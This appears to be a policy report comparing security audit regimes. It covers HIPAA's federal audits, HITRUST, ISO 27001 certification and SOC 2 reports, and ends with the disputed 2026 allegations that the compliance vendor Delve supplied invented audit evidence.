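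The better figures for health plans may partly reflect narrower testing. Eight of the 47 plans said they were fully insured group plans, to which only one privacy procedure applied, so some of the nine plans without findings may have had very little to be tested on. Six of the seven clearinghouses said they acted only as business associates, which exempted them from most of the privacy procedures. The civil rights office chose organisations to cover a range of types and sizes, so the percentages don't describe the industry as a whole. Small providers had difficulty with all three rules.

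KPMG recorded a cause for each of the 980 findings and observations. The most common, at 30%, was that the organisation did not know about the requirement. Most of these cases concerned parts of the rules that state explicitly what an organisation must do, which suggests that vague wording was not the only problem. A more precise rule would not help a clinic that has never heard of its duty to assess its risks, but an audit, or even the prospect of one, might.

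Harlow doubted that, even before the results came in. HHS was already publishing large data breaches on a list known as the "Wall of Shame", yet many organisations still had not encrypted their laptops. He saw little reason to expect a small audit programme to change their behaviour when public embarrassment had not.

### The second phase: fewer questions, no visits

HHS hired PwC to evaluate the pilot in 2013 and then ran no audits for more than three years. In November 2013 its inspector general found that the civil rights office had not assessed the risks, set priorities or put controls in place for the audits that HITECH required. AAPC's *OIG Calls for More HIPAA Enforcement* describes a later report, issued shortly before the second phase of audits, in which the inspector general asked for a permanent audit programme.

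The civil rights office announced the second phase in March 2016. It audited 166 covered entities and, in 2017, 41 business associates. Each organisation had ten business days to upload its documents through a website, and reviewers compared these with parts of the protocol without visiting the organisation. The office chose organisations at random within categories, then randomly assigned 103 of the covered entities to audits on privacy and breach notification and 63 to audits on security.

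The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) rates compliance with each provision from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 means the organisation complied fully or substantially, and a 3 means its attempt was inadequate. A 4 means its attempt was negligible, such as copying policies straight from a trade association's template. A 5 means there was no evidence of a serious attempt. The table leaves out organisations to which a provision did not apply.

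| Provision | Organisations rated | Rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *Covered entities* | | |
| Notifying patients of a breach on time | 96 | 76% |
| Posting the privacy notice on the website | 100 | 75% |
| Content of the privacy notice | 103 | 35% |
| Content of breach notifications | 98 | 30% |
| Risk analysis | 63 | 14% |
| Giving patients access to their records | 103 | 11% |
| Risk management | 63 | 6% |
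| *Business associates* | | |
| Risk analysis | 41 | 17% |
| Risk management | 41 | 12% |

Organisations did well on duties that are quick to check, such as linking to the privacy notice on their website, and badly on those that require continuing work. No covered entity got a 1 for risk analysis. Many said they had never received a patient's request for records, which the civil rights office found hard to believe because patients often ask for laboratory results and copies of bills. For its access policy, one organisation submitted a form for naming a representative.

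Risk assessment probably hadn't improved much in the five years after the pilot. In the pilot, 68% of organisations lacked a proper risk assessment, and in the second phase 86% rated 3 or worse. The mix of organisations can explain much of that difference, since nine in ten covered entities in the second phase were providers, and 80% of providers had failed in the pilot. The remaining gap is small enough to come from the change of method. Auditors in the second phase had only documents, which show whether a policy exists, and could not ask staff what they did.

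HHS published these results in December 2020, three years after the last audit. It had also planned a smaller number of full on-site audits for the second phase but never carried them out.

### The inspector general's review

*The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2024) examined how the civil rights office ran the programme from 2016 to 2020. It found that the second phase of audits tested only 8 of the protocol's 180 requirements. Two of the eight concerned security, and neither covered physical or technical safeguards, such as access controls on computer systems. No organisation was tested on all eight.

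The narrow scope is partly defensible. The civil rights office had little money, so it made sense to audit risk analysis and risk management, where the pilot had shown that organisations were failing. But an audit of these two administrative safeguards shows almost nothing about whether a hospital could keep out an intruder.

The follow-up is harder to defend. The office found serious compliance problems at more than 70 organisations but opened only three further reviews, one of them on security, and did not require any organisation to fix its problems. The office said that it lacked the staff and money to pursue every case, that it had designed the audits as voluntary technical assistance, and that demanding corrections might discourage organisations from taking part. It also argued that organisations could choose to pay a penalty instead of correcting a fault. The inspector general rejected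 this last point because an organisation that pays a penalty still has to comply with the rules.

The inspector general nevertheless concluded that the office had met its legal duty under HITECH. Congress had required periodic audits without setting a number or an interval, so 207 audits were enough, even though the office had conducted none since 2017. Yet Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity* cites the regulator's estimate of 822,600 covered entities and a million business associates. The pilot and the second phase together included 322 audits, or about one for every 5,700 organisations.

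The cost of audits explains much of this. At the pilot's price of $80,000 per audit, auditing every covered entity once would cost around $66 billion. Most are small and would be cheaper to audit, but even at a tenth of that price the total would exceed $6 billion. In 2024 the civil rights office collected about $9.9 million in settlements and penalties, roughly what it had paid KPMG. A regulator that pays for audits itself can penalise a few organisations as a warning to others, but it cannot audit them all every year.

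### HITRUST fills part of the gap

Insurers and hospitals still needed to know whether their contractors protected patient data, and a private market developed to meet that need. HITRUST, a company founded in 2007, published its first security framework in 2009, three years before the federal protocol. The framework combines requirements from HIPAA, ISO 27001, PCI DSS and US government standards into one list. In its fullest version, the list varies with the organisation's size, its systems and the regulations that apply to it, which turns HIPAA's "reasonable and appropriate" into specific requirements for a given organisation.

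To obtain a certificate, an organisation scores itself against the list and hires an assessor firm that HITRUST has approved. The assessor tests the scores, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before deciding whether to certify. The fullest certificate lasts two years, with a check halfway through. HITRUST later added smaller assessments whose certificates last a year. The scheme gave health care the qualified auditors, regular cycle and review of auditors' work that the federal programme lacked. As with PCI DSS, though, the organisation pays the assessor, and the body that reviews the work also earns its income from the scheme.

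Demand for HITRUST certification came mostly from customers. In 2015 five large health insurers, including Anthem, Humana and UnitedHealth, announced that they would require their business associates to get certified within two years. A billing company that served several insurers could replace many questionnaires with one certificate.

HITRUST certification did not replace the law or its enforcement. HHS does not recognise private certifications as proof of compliance, and a certified organisation can still face an investigation and a penalty. Rinker's 2013 list of next steps included a possible link between the audits and private certification, with a question mark, but HHS never made one. Congress came closer in January 2021, when it told HHS to consider whether an organisation had followed recognised security practices for the previous twelve months. Having followed them can reduce a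 fine or end an audit early. The act refers to federal guidelines and programmes and does not name HITRUST, but a certified organisation can use its assessment as evidence.

It is uncertain whether the certificate protects patients. HITRUST reports that under 1% of certified environments had a breach in 2022 and 2023, but organisations willing to pay for a demanding assessment probably had better security to begin with, and a certificate may cover only some of an organisation's systems. HITRUST also has an interest in reporting a low figure. Certification is voluntary, so contractors with demanding customers get it far more often than small medical practices, which struggled with all three rules in the pilot.

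### A third round, and a plan for yearly audits

HHS has officially restarted its federal audit programme, announcing a round for 2024 and 2025 that covers 50 organisations and the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware. Its audit page, last reviewed on 31 December 2024, describes these audits as initiated, but its civil rights office reported to Congress that it initiated no audits in 2024 because it lacked the money. Perhaps HHS had announced the round but not yet begun the work. The page lists no results later than those for 2016 and 2017. HHS was also surveying the organisations from that second phase, some seven years after their audits, to find out whether the audits had changed anything.

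Measured against the seven milestones, HIPAA has had published criteria and a method since 2012, but it has no accreditation for auditors, and federal audits have never become routine. More than 21 years after the Security Rule became binding, HIPAA has no working audit practice of its own.

In January 2025 HHS proposed requiring every covered entity and business associate to audit its own compliance at least once a year, either itself or by hiring someone. The audit would therefore work more like the PCI questionnaire than the KPMG visits, although Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* notes that business associates would also have to verify their technical safeguards to their clients. The proposal would also remove most of the distinction between required and addressable measures and make encryption and multi-factor authentication compulsory, with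 limited exceptions.

HHS estimated that the yearly audit would take two hours. EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), from a trade group for makers of health record software, reports that commenters repeatedly cited this figure as an example of HHS understating costs. The group has an interest in a lighter rule, but the commenters' criticism seems right. Two hours would allow about a minute and a half for each of the 77 security criteria in the 2012 protocol, and KPMG's auditors had needed several days on site.

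The proposal drew more than 4,700 comments. The HIPAA Journal reports an official cost estimate of $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. More than 100 health systems and other provider organisations joined an association of hospital technology executives in asking HHS to withdraw the proposal.

The new text would also leave some criteria undefined. It would require encryption that follows "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow the recommendations of an "authoritative source", without naming any standard or source. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) objects that organisations would have to guess which ones apply. It points out that HHS already names specific government publications in its breach guidance, so a rule can be neutral about technology and still say which standard applies.

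HHS had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), HHS moved the target to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a long-term action. The firm expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, also thinks a substantially revised version is most likely. The rule was still pending in November 2026, when the EHR Association urged HHS to name its sources in whatever it issued next.

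HHS may miss the target date. HITECH gave it three years to write a rule for sharing penalty money with people harmed by violations, and HHS now plans to propose one in November 2027, more than fifteen years late. Separate changes to the Privacy Rule became final in November 2026, five years and eleven months after they were proposed (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). At that pace, the yearly security audit would become law in December 2030, and organisations would then have 180 days from the rule's effective date to comply with most of it.

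## ISO 27001: a standard that existed before anyone required it

American hospitals were subject to a security law for years before auditors checked their compliance. ISO 27001, the information security standard, developed in the opposite order. British companies helped write it, and others paid outside auditors to check them against it, before any law required them to.

### From British advice to an international standard

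In the early 1990s Britain's trade ministry and a group of large companies began to collect good practice in information security into a code. *Information Security* (2002), published by the British standards body BSI, names Shell, Unilever, BT, Marks and Spencer and Midland Bank among the companies. BSI had published a version of the code by December 1993, when an MP asked the Home Office whether it had written the code into its contracts with computer suppliers. In reply, the minister cited the government's own security policy and risk-analysis methods (Hansard, 1993). Suppliers probably did not yet have to follow the code even to sell to the government, which had sponsored it.

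BSI issued the code as BS 7799 in February 1995. It advised organisations on what to consider, so an auditor could not easily fail a company for following it in its own way. According to O'Reilly's *ISO 27001*, an appendix to a book on the standard, companies could arrange independent inspections but could not get formal certificates, because the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, had no scheme for them. An interim scheme called c:cure was available from April 1997. In February 1998 BSI added a second part, a specification of what an organisation must do, which assessors could judge against.

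| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | UK trade ministry and companies draft a code of practice |
| February 1995 | BSI publishes the code as BS 7799 |
| April 1997 | Interim c:cure scheme opens |
| February 1998 | BSI publishes Part 2, the certifiable specification |
| 1999 | BSI revises both parts; accredited certification begins |
| 2000 | The code becomes an international standard, ISO/IEC 17799 (now 27002) |
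| 2005 | Part 2 becomes ISO/IEC 27001 |
| 2007 | ISO/IEC 27006 sets international rules for the certification bodies |
| 2013 and 2022 | Second and third editions of ISO/IEC 27001 |

Britain had a working audit practice by about 1999, some seven years after drafting began, if a small number of audits counts as routine. Internationally, 2007 is a fairer date, and the 2013 edition, the first revision of the international text, completed the steps to a mature practice. Both took years, but no company was required to comply in the meantime, so the delay did not leave companies bound by a rule that no one could check.

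Regulation seems to have had little influence on early adopters. *Information Security Standards*, a paper on why companies adopted the British standard, found that they valued access to best practice and did not see regulation as a significant driver, contrary to what the literature had suggested.

The 2022 edition is still current. Its only change since then is a 2024 amendment on climate, according to *ISO 27001* (2026), a guide from the compliance firm Bright Defense.

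### What the certificate covers

Whereas PCI DSS lists the controls a shop must have, ISO 27001 mostly sets out how an organisation should choose its own. The organisation sets a scope, assesses the risks to the information inside it, selects controls to address those risks, checks whether the controls work and corrects what doesn't. The certificate covers these routines, which together make up the organisation's information security management system.

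The organisation records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, which gives a reason for including or leaving out each control in a reference list at the back of the standard. The list had 133 controls in the 2005 edition and has 93 now. Suppose a payroll company decides that stolen laptops are its biggest risk. It encrypts them, and it leaves out the controls on software development because it writes no software. The auditor checks whether that reasoning is sound and whether the laptops are encrypted.

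This resembles HIPAA's addressable measures, which also let an organisation skip a safeguard if it writes down a good reason. But an outside auditor regularly reads the ISO document, whereas most American clinics could expect never to show theirs to anyone.

This flexibility also has drawbacks. Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues (2021), in *The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard*, reviewed 96 works and found researchers divided over the standard. Some praise it, while others find its requirements too formal and wide-ranging, and object that it gives guidance on what to do but not how, which makes the risk assessment depend heavily on the people doing it. Two competent teams could assess the same payroll company and choose quite different controls, and an auditor might reasonably accept both.

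### The audit and the layers above it

*Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An external auditor reads the organisation's documents in stage one, then in stage two assesses whether its practice meets the standard. An organisation that passes gets a certificate, typically valid for three years, and then needs a full renewal audit. Smaller surveillance audits normally take place each year in between. Getting a first certificate typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000, including training and consultants.

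In August 2025 the German certifier TÜV SÜD issued a typical certificate to DIN, Germany's standards body. TÜV SÜD's *Certificate* (2025) covers the development, operation and support of DIN's digital platforms for managing standards. It confirms that DIN meets the requirements of ISO 27001 and refers to the Statement of Applicability, but its wording doesn't show which controls DIN uses.

ISO does not certify anyone or control the bodies that do (ISO, 2009). Certification bodies such as TÜV SÜD do the audits and must follow general rules for certifiers and, for ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 27006. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK and DAkkS in Germany, accredit the certifiers. Finland's FINAS had accredited six for ISO 27001 by May 2025. A new edition of the certifiers' rules came out in March 2024, and certifiers had until 31 March 2026 to switch to it, according to TÜV NORD's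 *Client Information*.

The accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through an international agreement, so a customer in Spain can rely on a Finnish certificate. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which used to run this arrangement, merged with its counterpart for laboratories on 1 January 2026 to form Global Accreditation Cooperation, UKAS reported.

Unlike HIPAA, ISO 27001 therefore has a standing arrangement for checking the auditors. But the audited organisation still chooses and pays its certifier, and it can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited firm. IAF (2024) warned that such certificates look the same as accredited ones on the surface, and estimated that its online database was detecting 20,000 fake certificates a year across all management standards. The figure is a poor guide to how many audits are weak, because the IAF had an interest in making the unaccredited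 market look bad and a fake certificate is not the same as one issued after a lax audit.

### Counting certificates

ISO has published an annual survey of certificates since the early 1990s. The figures below for 2007 to 2022 come from ISO, and those for 2023 and 2024 come from *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary by the certification company GlobalSTD.

| End of year | ISO 27001 certificates | Sites covered |
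|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7,732 | |
| 2008 | 9,246 | |
| 2016 | 33,290 | |
| 2020 | 44,486 | 84,166 |
| 2022 | 71,549 | 120,128 |
| 2023 | 47,291 | 79,213 |
| 2024 | 96,709 | 179,877 |

The number of certificates in ISO's survey fell by a third in 2023 and then doubled, but the actual number did neither. Until 2023 the survey relied on certification bodies to report their numbers voluntarily, and some did not. Mesopartner, a development consultancy, noted that important certifiers in Japan, Britain, the United States and several other countries did not take part in the 2019 survey. ISO did not publish a list of participants, because many certifiers treat their client lists as trade secrets.

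China was missing from the 2023 survey, as Kline points out in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*. The largest national total for ISO 27001 in 2024 was 33,359, which is almost certainly China's, since China leads the survey by a wide margin in quality and environmental certificates. The 2023 total fell by about 24,000, so China's absence could explain the entire drop.

For 2024, ISO stopped asking for submissions and instead used the IAF's certificate database, which also has gaps. The IAF required certifiers to use the database from October 2024, but DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* told German certifiers that DAkkS would not enforce the requirement and that publishing their data there might break accreditation law.

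Growth varied from year to year, but the number of certificates rose by an average of about 16% a year from 2007 to 2022, and by about the same rate from 2022 to 2024, a period that spans the change of method. The match is partly luck, but it makes the new method an unlikely cause of most of the recent rise. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) announced the latest edition, which also counts certificates to ISO/IEC 42001, the counterpart standard for AI, for the first time.

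Even so, in 2024 there were still about 15 certificates to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, for each one to ISO 27001.

### When governments took it up

Governments mostly encouraged the standard before any of them required it. Culot and colleagues cite Japan, which explicitly promoted certification, and Australia, whose government preferred ISO 27001 to other security standards because it could accommodate local law. Japan was still among the ten countries with the most certificates in 2024.

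In August 2015, Germany's Federal Network Agency required electricity and gas grid operators to obtain certification based on ISO 27001 by 31 January 2018. The agency could set a deadline of about two and a half years because the standard, the certifiers and the accreditation body already existed.

The European Union's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, requires organisations in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. It has no general requirement for ISO 27001 certification, but a certificate is a convenient way to show that an organisation has a system for managing risk.

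Growth in the world total does not match these dates. It was slowest, at about 8% a year, between 2016 and 2020, when the German deadline fell, and fastest, at about 27% a year, between 2020 and 2022, before EU countries had to apply NIS2. This is only weak evidence that mandates mattered little, because one country's grid operators are too few to show up in a world total and changes in who answered the survey could account for some of the difference.

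Company-level evidence from Finland is a bit more informative. Özmen and colleagues searched the websites of 97 very large technology and media firms in the spring of 2025 and found that 35 had a current certificate. Nine had obtained their first in 2024 or 2025, as the new European rules were arriving. Six other firms had held certificates in recent years but showed no sign of renewing them, so the net gain may have been small.

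Özmen and colleagues summarise German surveys on why firms do or don't get certified to ISO 27001. Among 125 certified firms, those in information technology mainly wanted to satisfy customers, reach markets and improve their image, while those in other industries mainly wanted to comply with the law. Many firms that used the standard without a certificate had no plans to get one, and cited a lack of pressure from customers, legislators and their own top management. The law therefore seems to lead some firms to get certified when customer demand would not.

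Making the standard mandatory may also affect how seriously people take it. Culot and colleagues report one study in which staff opposed it when an outside authority imposed it. *Analysis of the User Acceptance for Implementing ISO/IEC 27001:2005* (2011), a study of Turkish public bodies, concluded that legislation should come only after organisations have adopted the standard, because otherwise they would treat it as a tedious workload. Its questionnaire measured attitudes, though, and staff who dislike the standard may still follow security measures such as encrypting their laptops.

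### Whether certified firms do better

Researchers know surprisingly little about the results of ISO 27001 certification, considering how many organisations hold certificates. Only 26% of the studies that Culot and colleagues analysed mentioned outcomes, and about half of those had empirical evidence. Three studies focused on the standard's impact.

Most of the later work measures financial outcomes. Some studies test whether a company's stock moves unusually when it announces a certificate. Özmen and colleagues list two that found no significant benefit, covering 32 and 25 firms, and one that found a positive reaction across 111 announcements. The first two samples were small enough to miss a modest effect, so the results don't necessarily conflict. *Information security and value creation* (Podrecca, Culot and colleagues, 2022) found that certification was associated with higher profitability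 and labour productivity, and to some extent with higher sales, among 143 US-listed firms. Well-run firms may be more likely to get certified, which could explain the association, and investors' reactions do not measure security.

The most relevant result is from a German survey by Mirtsch (2023), which Özmen and colleagues also describe. Certified firms had experienced fewer breaches than firms that followed the standard without a certificate. This is a better comparison than one with firms that ignored the standard, because both groups had made some effort. It still relies on firms to know about their breaches and report them, and, as with HITRUST's figures, the certified firms may have been more careful to begin with.

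### How little a certificate can cover

An organisation chooses the scope of its certification, which can be anything from one local office to the whole corporation. A bank could certify a single data centre and advertise its ISO 27001 certification while leaving its branches and call centres unexamined. Critics add that a firm can do the minimum even inside the scope. Culot and colleagues quote earlier work describing adoption that was "cosmetic and not substantial" and companies that "put in as little effort as possible".

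Defenders can answer that the scope is printed on the certificate. A narrow scope is often sensible. A publisher that uses DIN's platforms has little reason to pay for an audit of DIN's canteen contracts. Certifying one unit first also lets a company learn the method before extending it. A large customer can refuse a certificate that leaves out the service it is buying.

That answer works for customers who read the certificate. Only 18 of the 35 certified Finnish firms had put theirs online, and firms usually share the Statement of Applicability only on request. A hospital choosing a software supplier can ask for both documents and check in an afternoon whether the certificate covers the system that will hold its patients' records, which the logo on the supplier's website doesn't show.

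## SOC 2: an audit that customers require and no law does

American software suppliers that have to prove their security to a hospital often send a SOC 2 report, whereas European ones would send an ISO certificate. No law requires a SOC 2 report. Accountants developed it from an older audit standard, which became popular because of a law about company accounts.

### From payroll processors to "SAS 70 certified"

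In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which solved a problem in auditing companies that outsource work such as payroll. When a manufacturer pays an outside firm to run its payroll, some of the controls that keep the manufacturer's accounts accurate are at that firm, out of reach of the manufacturer's auditor. A payroll firm with 2,000 clients cannot host an audit team from each of them. Under SAS 70, it hired one auditor to examine its controls and write a report that all the clients' auditors could use.

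SAS 70 had no list of required control objectives, so the processor wrote its own. This worked well enough while the readers were accountants who knew what to look for.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after Enron collapsed. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and its outside auditor to attest to them. A company that outsourced its payroll was still responsible for the controls over it, so many companies began asking their suppliers for SAS 70 reports.

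Data centres and web hosts then began advertising themselves as "SAS 70 certified", though no such certificate existed and the standard concerned clients' financial statements. A host could write objectives that covered door locks and backups but not firewalls, and still get a clean report. In 2010 the research firm Gartner warned buyers that SAS 70 was not proof of security.

### How the audit overseer corrected its first attempt

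Section 404 also mandated an audit that its overseer later repaired. The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, adopted its first standard for these audits in March 2004, nineteen months after the act. It applied to larger companies for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. Auditors had to give one opinion on a company's controls and another on how its managers had assessed them. Many auditors tested controls that had little chance of affecting the accounts, and the first year cost companies far more than the government had predicted.

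The PCAOB issued guidance in 2005, heard complaints at public meetings and adopted a replacement standard in May 2007. Auditors now start from the financial statements and work down to the controls whose failure could cause a serious error. At a retailer with 300 shops, an auditor might once have tested petty cash procedures at dozens of them. The new standard lets the auditor skip petty cash, because no plausible loss from it would change the accounts much. The PCAOB also stopped requiring auditors to give an opinion on the managers' process and let them rely more on other people's work.

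A later government survey found that average compliance costs fell by about a fifth. Part of the drop probably came from companies getting used to the work. Smaller companies never had to go through these audits, because regulators kept postponing their deadline until Congress exempted them in 2010.

The corrected standard came just under five years after the law. The PCAOB could do this fairly quickly because it wrote the standard, inspected the audits and could make every auditor change. SOC 2 has no overseer with all of those powers.

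### Where the SOC 2 criteria came from

The AICPA already had security criteria when it designed SOC 2. In the late 1990s, it and its Canadian counterpart had launched WebTrust, a seal that an online shop could display once an accountant had examined its site. They had also launched SysTrust, a similar examination of whether a company's systems were reliable. Few companies bought either. The two bodies then combined the criteria into one set, the Trust Services criteria.

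In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 reports with SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports. SOC 1 covers controls that affect clients' accounts, which was the original purpose of SAS 70. SOC 2 covers controls over customers' data and uses the Trust Services criteria. The AICPA published a guide for the examinations the same year, and any licensed accountant with the right skills could perform one. SOC 2 therefore had criteria, a method and eligible auditors from the start, although the criteria had taken more than a decade to develop.

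| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1992 | AICPA issues SAS 70 |
| 1997–1999 | Accountants launch WebTrust and SysTrust |
| 2003 | Trust Services criteria combine the two |
| 2011 | SOC 1 and SOC 2 replace SAS 70 reports |
| 2014 | One set of "common criteria" replaces much of the overlap between categories |
| 2017 | AICPA rewrites the criteria around the control framework that most companies use for section 404 |
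| 2022 | AICPA revises the explanatory points but keeps the criteria |
| 2026 | AICPA proposes new criteria for 2027 |

The accounting firm Sikich said the common criteria were meant to improve clarity, reduce redundancy and better fit current technology. The AICPA published its draft of the next revision on 19 September 2016, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017), and auditors had to use the final version starting in December 2018.

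Those criteria are still in use, with the points of focus from 2022, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*. Points of focus are considerations that help an auditor apply a criterion, and a company does not have to satisfy each one. By revising only these, the AICPA could update the advice without making every company map its controls again.

The proposed 2027 criteria would go further by merging overlapping criteria, dropping some, adding others, and including the first points of focus on AI, according to Umesh (2026) in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and if the AICPA approves the text, it will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that in November the AICPA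 also proposed new criteria for how companies describe their systems in the reports. If the AICPA replaces the main criteria on schedule, they will have lasted about ten years.

### What a report covers, and who decides

The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The security category consists of the common criteria, which apply to every SOC 2 examination. The company decides whether to include any of the other four categories. A payments processor might add processing integrity because its customers care whether the amounts are correct. A company that stores medical images might add availability and leave out privacy, even if its customers want it included.

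The company also chooses its controls, as it would under ISO 27001. One SOC 2 criterion calls for a company to remove a user's access once the user is no longer authorised. PCI DSS requires a merchant to revoke a departing employee's access immediately. A SOC 2 client can allow one working day, or perhaps a week, and the auditor judges whether that control meets the criterion. Two suppliers with clean reports may therefore have committed to quite different controls.

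A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion, as of a single date, on whether the company has described its system fairly and whether its controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. Suppose a company promises to close a departing employee's account within one working day. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor reads the procedure and confirms that the company has put it in place. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor also samples 25 employees who left in those months and might find that two of their accounts stayed open for nine days. The report lists the test and the two exceptions. The overall opinion can still be clean if other controls made up for the lapse, so a customer who reads only the first page would miss the exceptions.

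A company with decent controls could get a SOC 2 Type 1 report quickly, but nobody can properly complete a Type 2 report in days, because the controls have to run for months before an auditor can say whether they worked.

The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the company's system to understand them. Most people therefore see only a badge on a website. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises companies that receive the reports to examine the scope, the rigour of the testing and the findings before relying on them.

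### Accountants who check other accountants

Accreditation bodies approve ISO 27001 certifiers but not SOC 2 auditors, who need an accountant's licence instead. Their firms normally have to go through peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of their work every three years. Most US states make this a condition of the licence. The reviewed firm usually chooses and pays its reviewer, but an independent committee has to accept the report. The PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 work.

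Peer reviewers had to look at only a few files, which turned out to be a weakness. An auditor who copies the same risk assessment, sample sizes and tests into every report could produce a file that looks fine by itself. In 2026 the AICPA warned that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* in the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine. If a reviewer finds warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, the AICPA now suggests comparing several engagements, often about five. It classes copied work as "nonconforming", which makes the firm more likely to get a poor peer review and have to let an outsider check its reports.

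Five files could be enough to catch a firm that signs 1,000 reports from one template, because almost any two would reveal it. But five files out of 1,000 are weak evidence about a firm that does most of its tests properly and skips some of them. From 1 June 2026, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of peer reviews of firms with SOC 2 practices before the reviews began. A specialist also rechecks the work of some peer reviewers. The AICPA says this programme has improved both the firms and the reviewers since the mid-2010s, but it gives no figures.

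### Cheaper reports, and what the software changed

Software vendors now sell tools that connect to a company's systems and collect SOC 2 evidence automatically, so staff no longer have to send dozens of screenshots. Accountants welcome the automation, but in *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026), several complain that vendors promise results within weeks or even hours and steer customers towards small accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of the assessment firm Schellman said you could compare any five reports from such a firm and find them "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it".

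The accountants' worry is understandable, since a firm with ten examiners that signs 1,000 reports a year has about two and a half working days of examiner time for each one. However, O'Brien and the others quoted work for firms that lose business to cheaper competitors, and none of them says how many reports are poor. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible, which may well be true. A small company with a modest but honest report is better off than one that never looked at its controls.

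The AICPA had anticipated the conflict of interest. Sensiba's *AICPA Emphasizes Auditor Independence in the SOC 2 Industry* reports that the AICPA's late-2022 guide heavily emphasized independence because audit firms and firms that prepare companies for audits had begun to sell each other's services. By April 2026 the concerns had become more specific. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that could compromise an auditor, including terms that let a software vendor set the audit fee or deadline, sit in on the auditor's meetings with the client, or charge the auditor for access to evidence. An auditor who depends on one vendor for most of its clients has an obvious reason to avoid displeasing that vendor.

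Raji and colleagues worried about audited companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Now a third company may choose the auditor and collect the payment, and its sales depend on its customers passing their audits.

### The dispute over Delve

The best-known case concerns Delve, a start-up that sold compliance software and, by its critics' account, promised results in days. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a customer alleged that Delve gave customers invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions for audit firms that signed them without real testing (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The allegations also covered ISO 27001. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, summarised a further allegation that Delve wrote conclusions before the observation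 periods had ended.

Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, stating that it does not issue reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently, and that its minutes and policies are templates for customers to edit. Kaushik, the chief executive, later admitted in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced that Delve would remove some audit firms from its network, offer customers free new audits and stop all automation that touched audit work. He also blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign.

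Delve accepts that it gave customers draft reports and pre-written minutes, and that many customers used auditors from its network. Delve and its accusers disagree about whether the auditors then did any real testing. The similarity of the reports doesn't settle this. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, an opinion piece by the head of another software company, repeats the allegation that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical. Delve answers that customers who adopt the same set of controls will get similar reports. That is fair for the list of controls, but the samples and results should still differ between companies. Dates would be better evidence, since a conclusion written in April cannot be based on tests of June's controls.

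DeepDelver's company was first quoted $15,000 and paid $6,000 after threatening to go elsewhere. That price included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack), which works out to at most $30 an hour for the test. DeepDelver admits that the company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. It wanted the report so that it could sell to customers who asked for one.

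By April, Delve had disappeared from the directory of its investor Y Combinator, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. One founder called this "parting ways". The article reports the accusations and the denial but no finding by a court, a regulator or the AICPA. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to other vendors. They may have had good reason to leave, or they may only have wanted a report that their own customers would still accept.

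### How far customers alone can spread a standard

Nobody keeps a public register of SOC 2 reports, so there is no count to compare with ISO's. SOC examinations are among the most popular of their type, according to a February article in the Journal of Accountancy. Software revenue gives a rough idea of the number. *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts annual recurring revenue in 2025 at about $220 million for Vanta and $98 million for Drata, two of the larger vendors. At $15,000 per customer, the highest price DeepDelver's company heard, they would have about 21,000 customers. Both vendors also sell help with other standards, and not every customer finishes an audit, so the number of SOC 2 reports they lead to could be much lower. Even so, far more companies get SOC 2 audits, which no law requires, than HHS has ever audited under HIPAA.

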